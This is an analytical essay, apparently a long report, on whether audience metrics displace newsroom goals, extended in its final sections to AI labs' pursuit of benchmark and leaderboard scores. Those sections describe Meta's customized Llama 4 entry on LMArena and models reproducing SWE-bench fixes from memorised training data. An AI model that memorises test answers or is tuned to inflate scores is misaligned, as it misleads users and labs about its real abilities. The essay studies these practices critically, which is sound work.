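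Fitting a metric to a newsroom still involves contestable choices. The German newspaper *Die Welt* scored every article out of 30, with up to 10 points for page impressions and up to 5 each for reading time, video views, social shares and bounce rate (how many visitors left without going further). The aim was to promote quality rather than clickbait, yet full marks for page impressions alone earned as many points as full marks for reading time and social shares combined. An article without a video could not score above 25 if it received no video points. The editor in chief emailed the scores to the whole newsroom every day. Nguyen argues in *Objectivity Laundering* that metrics can hide the fact that anyone made a choice, and a reporter who saw only the total might well have missed the choices behind it.

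Cherubini and Nielsen also found that most newsrooms fell short of editorial analytics, and that many collected data without a clear purpose. They acknowledge interviewing mainly people who promoted the use of data. Their study shows that some well-organized newsrooms aimed for controlled use of data, but it can't show how often the interviewees' colleagues practiced it.

Whether metrics correct a newsroom's goals depends partly on whether journalists receive the figures in time to learn from them. The American Press Institute's *How to build a metrics-savvy newsroom* applies a distinction from education between summative assessment, which grades finished work, and formative assessment, which helps people improve their work. The *Financial Times* came much closer to correction than a newsroom that posts a ranking of writers on a wall. Its audience team visited each desk, compared that desk's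 readers with the paper's typical audience and helped the journalists design an experiment.

Metrics, though, have probably not corrected the ignorance Gans described. The 2019 Columbia Journalism Review study found that education reporters in New York City were more open to hearing from readers than Gans's journalists had been, but still formed their picture of the audience in much the same way, largely from colleagues, sources and people they knew. The study covered only this one group, but its author, who had spent years on newsroom analytics at *The New York Times*, concluded that hiring a more diverse staff might do more to improve journalists' picture of their readers.

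### Displacement or justified revision

When an institution's goal changes after it starts measuring, the order of events fits both the critics' description of the change as goal displacement and the defenders' description of it as learning. Nguyen makes an exception for controlled use, in which people check a metric against their "own richer values," but this doesn't settle the matter because the defenders object to those values. For example, a newsmagazine editor who wrote for affluent professionals had a detailed idea of good journalism that left out many of the magazine's actual readers.

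A metric can properly change an institution's goal by giving evidence about its mission, but it displaces the mission when raising the number becomes reason enough for a change. The *Financial Times* once had reporters file stories late in the evening, a habit left over from print. It changed the schedule so that stories arrived when most readers visited, in the morning, around lunch and in the early evening. Traffic data prompted the change, but its purpose was to give people the news when they have time to read it.

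One test is therefore whether an institution can give reasons for its new goal without mentioning the metric. The *Financial Times* passes easily, but a competent press office could write such reasons for almost any institution. A sincere reason should also commit the institution to work that the metric doesn't reward. For example, if an editor cuts foreign coverage to serve local readers better, the paper should report on the school board even when few people click.

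Another test is whether the institution would keep the goal if the metric were no longer available. The *Financial Times* would have little reason to return to late filing if its tracking software failed, but a site that covered celebrity feuds only for the traffic would have little reason to continue without traffic data. The test can mislead, because staff may keep a displaced goal out of habit or abandon a worthwhile one because they can no longer tell whether they are achieving it.

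Another useful test is whether the data ever lead an institution to do something that won't raise its numbers. If the networks in the 1970s had taken their audience research seriously and learned how many of their viewers were old and poor, one newsroom might have explained more clearly how government policy affected pensions, although sponsors had little interest in those viewers. Another might have changed its stories to attract younger people. Both would have responded to the data, but only the first would have used them to serve its existing viewers.

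### The cuts at *The Washington Post*

*The Washington Post* put the defenders' argument into practice in February 2026, when it laid off more than 300 of its roughly 800 journalists. It closed the sports and books departments and sharply reduced foreign and local coverage. *Washington Post to cut one-third of all staff* (Tobitt, 2026) reproduces a memo in which executive editor Matt Murray told staff that the paper too often wrote "from one perspective, for one slice of the audience." Gans had made much the same criticism of the newsmagazines. Murray also said that the *Post*'s central purpose had not changed, and that it would "measure and deepen what resonates with customers." According to The American Bazaar, he told staff that leadership had used readership data to decide which areas to cut.

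Murray offered some reasons that did not depend on the data, such as whom a story serves and how it helps people understand the world. The paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, went further in relying on the data in a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *'Washington Post' CEO departs after going AWOL during massive job cuts* (2026): "The data tells us what is valuable and where to focus." Readership data can show which stories people read, but Bezos also attributed to it the judgment that those stories are the valuable ones.

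The *Post* had been losing tens of millions of dollars a year, so it might have made cuts even if nobody there had changed their mind about what good journalism is. According to TheWrap's *The Washington Post Lost Over 60,000 Subscribers Following Winter Layoffs*, Bezos planned to halve the newsroom's budget and double the productivity of the remaining staff, while protecting core coverage such as investigative journalism.

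The readership figures were also a poor guide to what readers thought of each department. The paper's traffic from unpaid search results had fallen by nearly half in three years, and more than 375,000 digital subscribers, about 15 percent of the total, had canceled after Bezos blocked an endorsement of Kamala Harris for president and narrowed the focus of the opinion pages. Readers who canceled over the endorsement probably stopped reading the sports pages too, even if they liked the sports coverage.

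The *Post* lost more than 60,000 further subscribers after the layoffs. Some may have been protesting against Bezos or the treatment of the staff, and others may have missed the coverage. An owner who follows readers' choices has as much reason to heed these cancellations as the figures that led to the cuts, because readers chose to cancel too.

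## Do audience numbers change what gets published?

Managers at *The Washington Post* said that readership data had guided their cuts. Editors seldom say that such data influenced an individual story, and Petre and Christin got much of their evidence about traffic's influence from interviews. Other researchers have compared audience figures with what newsrooms did next, and their results can help test the four views. If metrics take over the mission, popular stories should gain space almost everywhere. If institutions decide what metrics mean, the effect should vary between newsrooms. If dependence is the cause, the effect should be largest where clicks bring in most of the money. Defenders of metrics would expect popular stories about politics to gain space as well as those about celebrities.

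### How cross-lagged analysis works

Prominent stories tend to be popular, which could be because editors promote what readers click on or because readers click on what they see first. Cross-lagged analysis tries to separate these explanations by measuring placement and popularity at two different times. For example, it tests whether a story's popularity at noon predicts its placement at one o'clock, after controlling for its placement at noon. It also tests whether placement at noon predicts popularity at one o'clock, after controlling for popularity at noon.

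Take four imaginary stories from four different days. Placement runs from 1 to 5, and 5 is the top of the homepage.

| Story | Placement at noon | Clicks at noon | Placement at 1 p.m. | Clicks at 1 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 900 | 4 | 840 |
| B | 4 | 300 | 3 | 320 |
| C | 2 | 900 | 3 | 800 |
| D | 2 | 300 | 2 | 280 |

A and B started in the same place, but A had 600 more clicks and finished one place higher. C and D differ in the same way. A and C had equal clicks at noon, and A, which was two places higher, had only 40 more an hour later. To compare places with clicks, researchers convert both to standard deviations, which measure how much each figure usually varies. Here, one standard deviation more clicks at noon predicts a placement 0.71 standard deviations higher at one o'clock. The relationship in the other direction is much weaker, since a placement one standard deviation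 higher at noon predicts only 0.08 standard deviations more clicks at one o'clock.

Suppose that nobody in the newsroom could see the clicks, and that A was a breaking story about a factory fire and C was one about a minister's arrest. Readers rushed to the first reports at noon. By one o'clock reporters had confirmed deaths at the factory and charges against the minister, so the editors kept A where it was and moved C up. The table would look the same. The growing importance of the news would have caused both the early clicks and the later placement, but the method would have wrongly attributed the placement to the clicks.

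### Placement on the homepage

*Audience Clicks and News Placement* (Lee, Lewis and Powers, 2014) used this method on three American newspaper websites. It found that clicks affected where editors later placed a story, that this effect grew as the day went on, and that placement had no overall effect on later clicks.

Zamith (2016), in *On Metrics-Driven Homepages*, reports that popular stories became slightly less prominent on average over the two weeks of the study. A rise of one rank in popularity led to a fall of 0.15 of a rank in prominence. The effect was positive at one of the three sites, negative at another and absent at the third. Editors may respond to clicks by demoting a popular story because most visitors have already read it.

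The finding that placement did not bring clicks is also doubtful. Leung and Strumpf (2024), in *Disentangling Demand and Supply of Media Bias*, estimated that appearing on the homepage increased tweets about an article by 35 percent at *The New York Times* and 162 percent at *The Wall Street Journal*. Being on the homepage at all matters more than being one place higher on it, which may explain some of the difference between the two findings. A lagged analysis can also miss readers who respond to a new position before the next measurement.

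In a larger study of his own, Zamith used software to save the homepages of 14 big American newspapers every 15 minutes for about two months in late 2014, collecting 29,465 stories. He compared the five most prominent positions on each homepage with the top five stories on the site's public list of most-viewed articles. At the typical newspaper, only a third of the prominent stories ever made the list, and about a fifth made it before editors moved them out of the top positions. Popularity could hardly have influenced the placement of the other four-fifths.

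Zamith then focused on the eight newspapers where popularity had more opportunity to affect editors' choices. At seven of them, editors were less likely to remove a story from the top positions in the next 15 minutes if it was on the most-viewed list. The risk of removal was 22 percent lower at *The Washington Post* and 62 percent lower at *The Star-Ledger* in Newark. At the eighth, the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel*, it was 21 percent higher.

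From one hour to the next, a better rank on the list had no significant effect on a story's placement on the page at three newspapers and a slightly negative effect at four. At *The Wall Street Journal*, the only significant effect was positive and tiny. The largest estimate, at Cleveland's *Plain Dealer*, implies that a story rising from fifth to first on the list would fall only about one position on the page. Editors seem to have left popular stories up for longer while making room above them for newer ones. The breaking-story problem may also explain some of the longer stays, since a major story attracts readers and keeps its place whether or not anyone checks the list.

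Most-viewed lists are a weak measure of what editors see. They show the order of the stories but not the gaps between them, so a story with ten times as many readers as the next looks the same as one with just ten more readers. A story can also move up the list because another moved down. The lists themselves attract clicks, because readers use them to find something to read. *What is popular gets more popular?* (2024), a Dutch study of such feedback loops, had much better data because it used complete click logs from five regional newspapers, with 12.1 million views recorded minute by minute. Few researchers get access to such logs, and those who have only a list may underestimate how strongly editors respond to a sudden surge in readers.

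Editors can overrule popularity. Leung and Strumpf found that articles with more tweets in a given hour tended to stay on both homepages for longer. But they describe a *Times* report on the deaths of 46 migrants in Texas that drew more than 600 tweets in two hours and left the homepage within the next hour. A *Times* article about people who had marched on January 6, 2021, had about 200 tweets by noon on its first day and stayed up for more than two days. Across the *Times* sample, articles with a more liberal slant lasted longer even after Leung and Strumpf accounted for tweets. They treat this as a sign of the newspaper's own preferences. Such preferences may be unwelcome in a newspaper, but they suggest that its editors don't simply follow readers.

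### Follow-up stories and choice of topics

Moving a headline takes almost no effort, but a second article takes up a reporter's time. Welbers, van Atteveldt and colleagues (2016), in *News selection criteria in the digital age*, therefore looked at whether popular stories led to more reporting. They followed the print and online editions of five national newspapers in the Netherlands for six months and found that the subjects of the most-viewed articles were more likely to be covered again. According to Zamith, this held for the websites of three of the five. The objection about breaking news applies to this study too, perhaps more than to the homepage studies, because a developing story will attract readers today and need another article tomorrow.

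The economist Ananya Sen and the marketing professor Pinar Yildirim studied how clicks affected coverage on the website of a large Indian newspaper, and summarized their work in a 2015 column for Ideas for India. To separate the effect of clicks from that of a story's importance, they used rain, which keeps people indoors and online, and power cuts, which keep them offline. If a story that breaks on a wet day gets more follow-up articles than a similar story that breaks on a dry one, the extra clicks are the likely reason. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Yildirim said that about 700 more clicks led to roughly three more days of coverage and three more articles.

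The effect was significant for hard news, such as politics and business, but not for entertainment or sports, although Yildirim's example in the interview was a story about Kim Kardashian. This is good evidence that clicks themselves can change coverage, though it comes from one newspaper. The conclusion also depends on the weather affecting readers but not reporters. In a long spell of rain, reporters might stay at their desks and write another article about a story they had already covered.

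Mukerjee, Yang and Peng (2023), in *Metrics in action*, tested a broader set of publishers. They sorted 2.23 million Facebook posts by 29 news outlets, from 2015 to 2019, into 1,005 topics. For each topic and day, they compared the reactions, comments and shares with those on the outlet's other posts, then tested whether the outlet posted more on that topic the next day. In simplified form, their model is:

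coverage today = b₁ × log(the outlet's engagement yesterday) + b₂ × the outlet's coverage yesterday + b₃ × all outlets' coverage yesterday + b₄ × log(all outlets' engagement yesterday) + fixed differences between outlets, topics and dates

The first coefficient, b₁, measures how much an outlet responds to its own audience. The terms for all outlets account for breaking news. When a hurricane hits, everyone covers it and readers everywhere respond, so the model attributes the next day's posts to the hurricane rather than to one outlet's likes. It cannot separate the effect of the news from the effect of likes when a story matters mainly to one outlet's readers.

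With these controls, doubling engagement raised coverage the next day by 0.02 standard deviations. If a topic's share of an outlet's posts usually varied by five percentage points, that would be an increase of a tenth of a percentage point. The effect faded and was no longer significant after the fourth day. Breitbart, a right-wing site, responded most strongly, at 0.07 standard deviations. More conservative outlets were generally more responsive, but a handful of them accounted for most of that pattern. These figures describe what outlets posted on Facebook, where a social media editor may choose among articles that reporters would have written anyway.

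Financial incentives seem to make outlets respond more strongly to audience numbers. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Cagé, Hervé and Mazoyer, which found that a story's popularity on social media led to more coverage in the mainstream press, even after accounting for how newsworthy the story was. The effect was stronger at outlets that relied more on advertising, as the dependence view predicts.

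### Experiments with journalists

An experiment avoids the breaking-story problem because the researcher invents the numbers. In *Beaten by Chartbeat?*, Lamot and Van Aelst (2019) asked 136 political journalists in Belgium to imagine that they ran their outlet's website and to rank five headlines. One headline varied in its topic (youth unemployment or a popular television show), in whether the news was good or bad, and in the Chartbeat figures shown with it (rising, falling or none).

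The traffic figures clearly affected where journalists placed the television story. On a scale where 5 was the most prominent position, they placed it at 2.52 on average when its traffic was rising, 1.64 when they saw no figures and 1.38 when its traffic was falling. The figures barely changed the placement of the unemployment story, and the difference was not statistically significant. Whether a story was hard or soft news had about five times as large an effect as the traffic figures, by the study's measure. Journalists with decades of experience responded no differently from newer ones.

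Only about 11 journalists saw each of the experiment's 12 versions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on hard news. Its only hard-news topic was unemployment, which Lamot and Van Aelst acknowledge is a classic, substantial subject that journalists might protect more than they would other political news.

Riemann and Ehrlich (2025), in *Up or Out?*, ran a larger experiment on a different decision, whether to take an article off the homepage. They showed 412 German-speaking journalists a made-up news site and asked about an article on coffee. The article had a political version about a café named after Vladimir Putin, a cultural version about the decline of Italian espresso bars, and a consumer-advice version about coffee capsules. Three groups saw a traffic light showing that the article's performance was below average, average or above average, and a fourth group saw no light.

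Journalists were more willing to remove the article when the light was red (3.19 on a five-point scale) than when there was no light (2.85) or the light was green (2.62). Again the effect was small, and the article's topic mattered slightly more than the light. The light influenced journalists no less when the article was political. The gap between red and green was 0.83 points for the Putin café, 0.51 for the capsules and 0.42 for the espresso bars, although these differences between topics were not statistically significant.

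Unlike these two experiments, others tied writers' pay to audience numbers. Capozza and colleagues describe a field experiment by Balbuzanov and colleagues (2025) in which some writers at a Kenyan news outlet were paid by the click and others by the article. Those paid by the click produced less local news and more attention-grabbing political stories, and their language became less positive. In an experiment by Berger (2026), German journalists wrote more negative and emotional headlines when they were paid to attract attention. Readers clicked on such headlines more but learned less. Serra-Garcia (2026) similarly found that American freelancers with an incentive to attract attention wrote summaries of scientific research that drew more clicks but were less informative.

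These are the clearest results in this literature, and they fit what Gawker's writers told Petre about being paid for traffic. Tying writers' pay to audience numbers can change the subjects they write about, while only displaying the numbers changes a few headlines.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree most plainly about hard and soft news.

| Study | What could change | Which kind of news responded |
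|---|---|---|
| Lamot and Van Aelst | Rank on an imaginary homepage | Soft only |
| Sen and Yildirim | Days of follow-up coverage | Hard only |
| Mukerjee and colleagues | Topics posted on Facebook the next day | No significant difference |
| Riemann and Ehrlich | Removal from an imaginary homepage | No significant difference |

The Belgian and Indian results may differ because placing a story and following it up are separate decisions. An editor can move a story about television up the page in seconds, and few colleagues will object, but there is often nothing to add the next day. A corruption case produces new documents, denials and court dates, so an editor who sees that readers care can easily assign more articles. If so, clicks mainly affect where soft news appears and how much follow-up reporting hard news gets. Nobody has tested this by measuring both decisions in the same newsroom.

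Countries and newsrooms also differ, as the institutional view predicts. Riemann and Ehrlich cite a 2019 study by Mario Haim in which popular articles stayed on the homepage longer at American news sites but not at German ones. The differences among Zamith's 14 newspapers are harder to attribute to national culture, since all were American and had roots in print.

The largest gap in the evidence is that most of these studies measured what happened within minutes, hours or days of a change in popularity, while the pessimistic view is about how editors change over years. An editor who has learned what readers click on will put those stories at the top from the start, leaving little to adjust when the figures arrive. A newsroom that already chose stories entirely to suit its audience's tastes could therefore show almost no effect of clicks on later placement. Zamith also reports that, across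 five British news sites, being on the most-read list kept articles on the homepage longer at quality newspapers than at tabloids. This surprising result may have occurred because the tabloids were already choosing popular stories.

The overlap between editors' and readers' choices is a better sign of slow change. By that measure, audience numbers did not dictate what the newspapers Zamith studied featured in 2014, because most of their prominent stories never became popular. The overlap ranged from 12 percent at *The Salt Lake Tribune* to 55 percent at the *Star Tribune* in Minneapolis. Repeating the count at the same newspapers today would show whether editors' and readers' choices have converged.

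Even convergence would not prove that metrics caused it. Capozza and colleagues describe research on Craigslist, the free classified advertising site, which took business from local newspapers as it spread across the United States. Newspapers that relied most on classified advertising cut staff and covered local politics less. A researcher who looked only at newsrooms that installed dashboards in those years might have attributed these changes to the dashboards.

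### What editors said and what they did

The studies provide strong evidence that audience figures change what journalists do, usually by a small amount and more when pay is involved. They provide much less evidence about journalists' goals. The Indian newspaper could have added three days of coverage because its owner demanded traffic, because an editor believed that popular stories are important ones, or because it discovered that readers needed to know more about a subject.

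In interviews, Dutch editors told Welbers and colleagues that using clicks to select news conflicted with their professional norms, yet their newspapers gave popular subjects more coverage. The journalists in Riemann and Ehrlich's experiment responded to the traffic light as a group, even though they rated audience data at only 2.49 out of 5 as a guide to choosing news and 2.06 as a support for journalistic values.

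We would expect application capture to produce such a gap between stated values and conduct. The experiments come close to the test for it, because journalists used the figures even though nothing depended on them. In the Belgian study, even those who did not routinely see audience data seem to have been influenced. However, the journalists were playing the part of a website editor, and may have acted as if they were under the pressures a real editor faces. Consulting readers about where to place an item about a television show is also reasonable, since much of the item's purpose is to entertain them.

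The Dutch gap has other explanations. Some editors may have known that they followed clicks and been embarrassed to say so. Others may have been right that they didn't follow clicks, if developing stories caused both the clicks and the follow-ups. The people Welbers and colleagues interviewed may not have made the decisions that showed up in the data. Sen and Yildirim's method could help. If Dutch newspapers also gave more coverage to stories that happened to break in bad weather, the editors' account would be much harder to believe.

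Riemann and Ehrlich's 15 longer interviews show in more detail how a metric can influence a newsroom that still chooses stories by its own standards. Journalists often picked a story for its news value and used the figures to decide how long to display it. An editor at a local outlet gave an article about an hour to attract clicks before reacting. Quick removal was especially common for public affairs stories that the newsroom had covered out of a sense of duty. The newsroom could truthfully say it had published them, but few homepage visitors would have had a chance to see them. That looks like application capture, but some journalists said they couldn't keep unread articles in prominent positions, and they might have left them up longer if they could.

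## Do AI labs work toward benchmark scores or toward what the scores measure?

Like editors, AI labs want to know whether their work is good but can't measure that directly. They have many numbers that seem to indicate how good a model is. Most come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which anyone can score a model. Others come from leaderboards, which rank rival models. A lab may use these numbers to find out what its model can do, or it may build the model to raise them.

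### How votes become a ranking

The leaderboard that labs watched most closely in 2025 was LMArena, which began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types in a question, and two models answer it anonymously. The visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain how the site turns these contests, which it calls battles, into scores. Counting each model's wins would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every competitor a strength, π, and assumes that

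P(A beats B) = π_A ÷ (π_A + π_B)

Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If A wins 60 percent of its battles with B, A is 1.5 times as strong. If B also wins 60 percent of its battles with C, then A is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, times as strong as C and should win 69 percent of their battles, even if they have never been compared directly. The site converts the strengths into points on a scale from chess. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of the time, and one with a 20-point lead about 53 percent.

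LMArena is a platform in the same sense as *U.S. News*, and customers, investors and journalists read its ranking. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) notes that companies often consult such rankings when choosing a model. On November 14, 2024, a Google model took first place on LMArena. An OpenAI model passed it on November 20, and a second Google model took the lead a day later. Developing a new model takes longer than a week, so Singh and colleagues suspect that the labs were testing several versions at once.

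Labs had good reasons to take the votes seriously. Older benchmarks consisted largely of multiple-choice questions, which few people ask a chatbot, whereas Arena visitors can ask whatever they like. Defenders of audience metrics make much the same argument for listening to readers. But software developers are overrepresented among the voters, and in one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and nobody mentioned Chaucer. The site also rejects prompts longer than 12,000 characters, so the votes don't measure how well a model reads a long contract.

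### Private tests and unequal data

Singh and colleagues studied about two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began investigating the site's practices after noticing that the site seemed to show voters one of Cohere's models less often than rivals' models.

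"The Leaderboard Illusion" is best known for its finding that companies privately tested unreleased models on Chatbot Arena. Using battles collected from January to March 2025, the paper identified 27 private variants that Meta had entered under aliases shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate image leaderboard, for a total of 43. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none. A company could test many variants, release whichever it liked and leave the other scores unpublished.

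A lab also gets data from every battle its model takes part in, because the site sends the model the voter's question. The study estimates that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while the 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, received 29.7 percent between them. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34 percent of the battles in a day. The highest daily share for a model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3 percent.

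To measure how much this data helped, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, changing only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with another AI model as the judge. Against the same opponent, the copy with no Arena data won 23.5 percent of the time, the copy with 30 percent Arena data won 42.7 percent, and the copy with 70 percent won 49.9 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the copies scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent respectively. The Arena data therefore greatly improved results on Arena questions but not on MMLU, though there was little reason to expect practice at conversation to improve a model's knowledge.

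Arena data is more valuable to a lab because some questions repeat. Of the questions that Cohere's models received through the Arena in December 2024, 7.3 percent came up again word for word in January, so a lab that keeps one month's questions has already seen some of the next month's.

The site also stops showing voters most of the older models. Singh and colleagues counted 205 that it had almost stopped showing, although it listed only 47 as retired. Removing models can distort the ranking because the questions change over time. In a simulation with four models, they shifted the questions from one kind of task to another, and removing one model halfway through changed the order of the other three.

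LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. According to LMArena, any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, large labs entered more because they built more, and the site had published its rules in March 2024. It showed the best models to voters more often to make the site more pleasant to use. It also objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters, so a gain there does not prove a gain on the leaderboard. But it agreed to mark retired models. If a provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena promised to label the resulting score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes came in.

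In its first response, LMArena stressed that it published a score only for the model a company released. The programmer Simon Willison found the response disappointing because it didn't address what happens when a company enters dozens of models and releases the one with the highest score.

### The best of 27

Choosing the highest score inflates the published score even when the variants are identical. Suppose a lab enters 27 equally good variants, and the limited number of votes gives each score a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. About two-thirds of the scores will be within 10 points of the true value, but the highest will almost certainly be more than 10 points too high. The largest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the lab can expect to publish a score about 20 points too high.

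| Variants tested | Expected error in the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Most of the advantage comes from the first 10 variants. A limit of three variants per company, which Singh and colleagues suggest as an example, would reduce the advantage to 8 points.

A standard deviation of 10 points is realistic for the score of a model early in its testing. Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and the two entries scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 10 if these are the usual 95 percent margins. LMArena replied that the margins overlap, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a lab exploits such noise when it publishes only its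 best result.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* and LMArena give different estimates of how much testing several variants privately can raise a lab's score. The paper's summary of its private-testing results puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants, but its description of the same simulation gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, which implies a standard deviation of only 5 points. At that level of noise, the best of 27 variants would score about 10 points too high. In its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread that produced their result. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than chance would produce after thousands of votes.

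LMArena is also right that the error fades. If 3,000 votes produced a score 20 points too high, another 3,000 fresh votes would reduce the error to about 10 points, and 27,000 instead would reduce it to 2. But a lab announces its score on launch day, when the press is paying attention, and few reporters check the score again a month later.

The technical note's best point is that variants also differ in quality, and one purpose of a benchmark is to help a lab find its best model. Suppose the real differences among the 27 variants also have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then be about 28 points above average, and half of that lead will be real. Singh and colleagues found a larger gap when they entered two different versions of another Cohere model, both of which had done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between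 them.

However, a genuine lead on the Arena means only that voters prefer the model's answers. A lab that picks the top scorer from 27 variants moves its product toward the tastes of people who compare two short replies and vote. Whether this is learning what users want or gaming depends on how well those tastes match the model's purpose, and the score doesn't measure that match.

### Llama 4

Meta's conduct at the launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 was easier to judge. Its announcement, quoted in Willison's *llama 4*, credited a model called Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena." The score put Maverick above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then noticed that the Maverick on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released.

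LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference," in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). It published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the released version to the leaderboard. That version ranked 32nd, according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. heise online points out that the rules had not expressly forbidden customized models. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on benchmark questions.

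Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, gave a less favorable account in a *Financial Times* interview reported in January 2026. "Results were fudged a little bit," he said. In the fuller quotation in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he added that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results." By his account, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organization. In June 2025 Meta hired Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, as part of a $14 billion deal, and he went on to run a new lab for Meta's most advanced models.

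LeCun was not a neutral witness. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he was leaving to found a competing company, considered large language models a dead end and disliked the new chain of command. He also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so his account may be secondhand. Still, it matches what testers had found independently.

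On the five-step scale, this was gaming, because the leaderboard score rose without any improvement in the model that people could download. Yet Meta's decision to release a different model from the one it entered in Arena is some evidence against a deeper change in its goals. If Meta had come to believe that the highest Arena score identified the best model, it should have released the version that earned it. The decision may have had other reasons, such as cost or a deadline, but somebody at Meta evidently thought that a good product and a good Arena entry were different things.

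Zuckerberg may have been punishing people for violating a standard that Meta itself held, or he may have been reacting to users' disappointment with Llama 4 and the company's public embarrassment. Nobody outside Meta knows whether he would have treated the team the same way if the model had been excellent or if nobody had noticed the switch.

### Retiring SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's treatment of two coding benchmarks looks much more like controlled use. The first, SWE-bench, collects real bug reports from 12 open-source software projects written in Python, along with the fixes programmers made. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix that passes tests it cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 that seemed fair. Scores on this smaller set, called SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements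 of new models.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other labs to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, so the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. One task asked for an improvement to a program that draws diagrams of code, but its tests accepted only solutions with a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the instructions. Other tasks had tests that checked for repairs the instructions hadn't requested.

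The 59.4 percent applies to the 138 difficult tasks, so it amounts to about 82 of all 500 tasks. A model that failed those 82 and solved every other task would score 83.6 percent, and the leading models were already at 80.9 percent. To improve much further, they would have to pass tests that a competent programmer would have failed.

Models could do that if they had been trained on the answers. The bug reports and fixes were all public, and labs train their models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three reproduced material from at least some of the tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's identification number, reproduced details of the problem and its fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In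 one, its reasoning contained information about a later version of the software, the first to include a setting that the tests required.

This doesn't prove that any lab cheated, because a model can learn a fix from the public record without anyone intending it. The effect on the score is the same either way. Unlike Meta's special version of Maverick, a fix learned this way can also mislead the lab.

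OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

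The numbers are worse than for the first benchmark. A score of 80.3 percent means passing 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. Even if the model solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones by the first count, or 105 by the second. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix would pass, and others required details that a model could only guess or remember. A rise of 57 points in eight months surely reflected real progress in coding, but part of the final score measured something other than coding ability.

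### Controlled use or the next target

OpenAI seems to pass the test for controlled use, since it dropped two faulty metrics within months. It paid engineers to look for faults, published evidence that its own model had memorized answers, and withdrew advice it had recently given the industry. If it had wanted only a high score, it could more easily have kept quiet about the faults and reported 81 percent.

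OpenAI also had a use for accurate scores beyond publicity. It tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. A test that rejects correct solutions could make a dangerous model look harmless. This gives the company a reason to check its benchmarks that a newsroom with a traffic target never had. But the staff who want accurate scores for safety may work beside others who want impressive ones for the launch.

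But the timing made the decision a smaller sacrifice than it looks. OpenAI dropped each benchmark when the best scores had reached about 80 percent and did little to help customers choose a model. It would have given up more by abandoning a test on which it had a long lead. Like the original, its first replacement consisted of tasks that software had gathered from the public history of programming projects, and it failed for some of the same reasons. A newsroom that replaces page views with unique visitors has similarly changed its metric without asking whether it should pursue traffic.

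After the second failure, OpenAI reconsidered the design and called for coding benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. It had already taken a similar approach in GDPval, its benchmark of tasks from many occupations. Experts in each field write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade each answer as a whole. Such benchmarks are expensive to build and slow to score. If OpenAI and its rivals keep using them even when a cheap automatic test would show faster progress, the case for controlled use will be much stronger than it is now.

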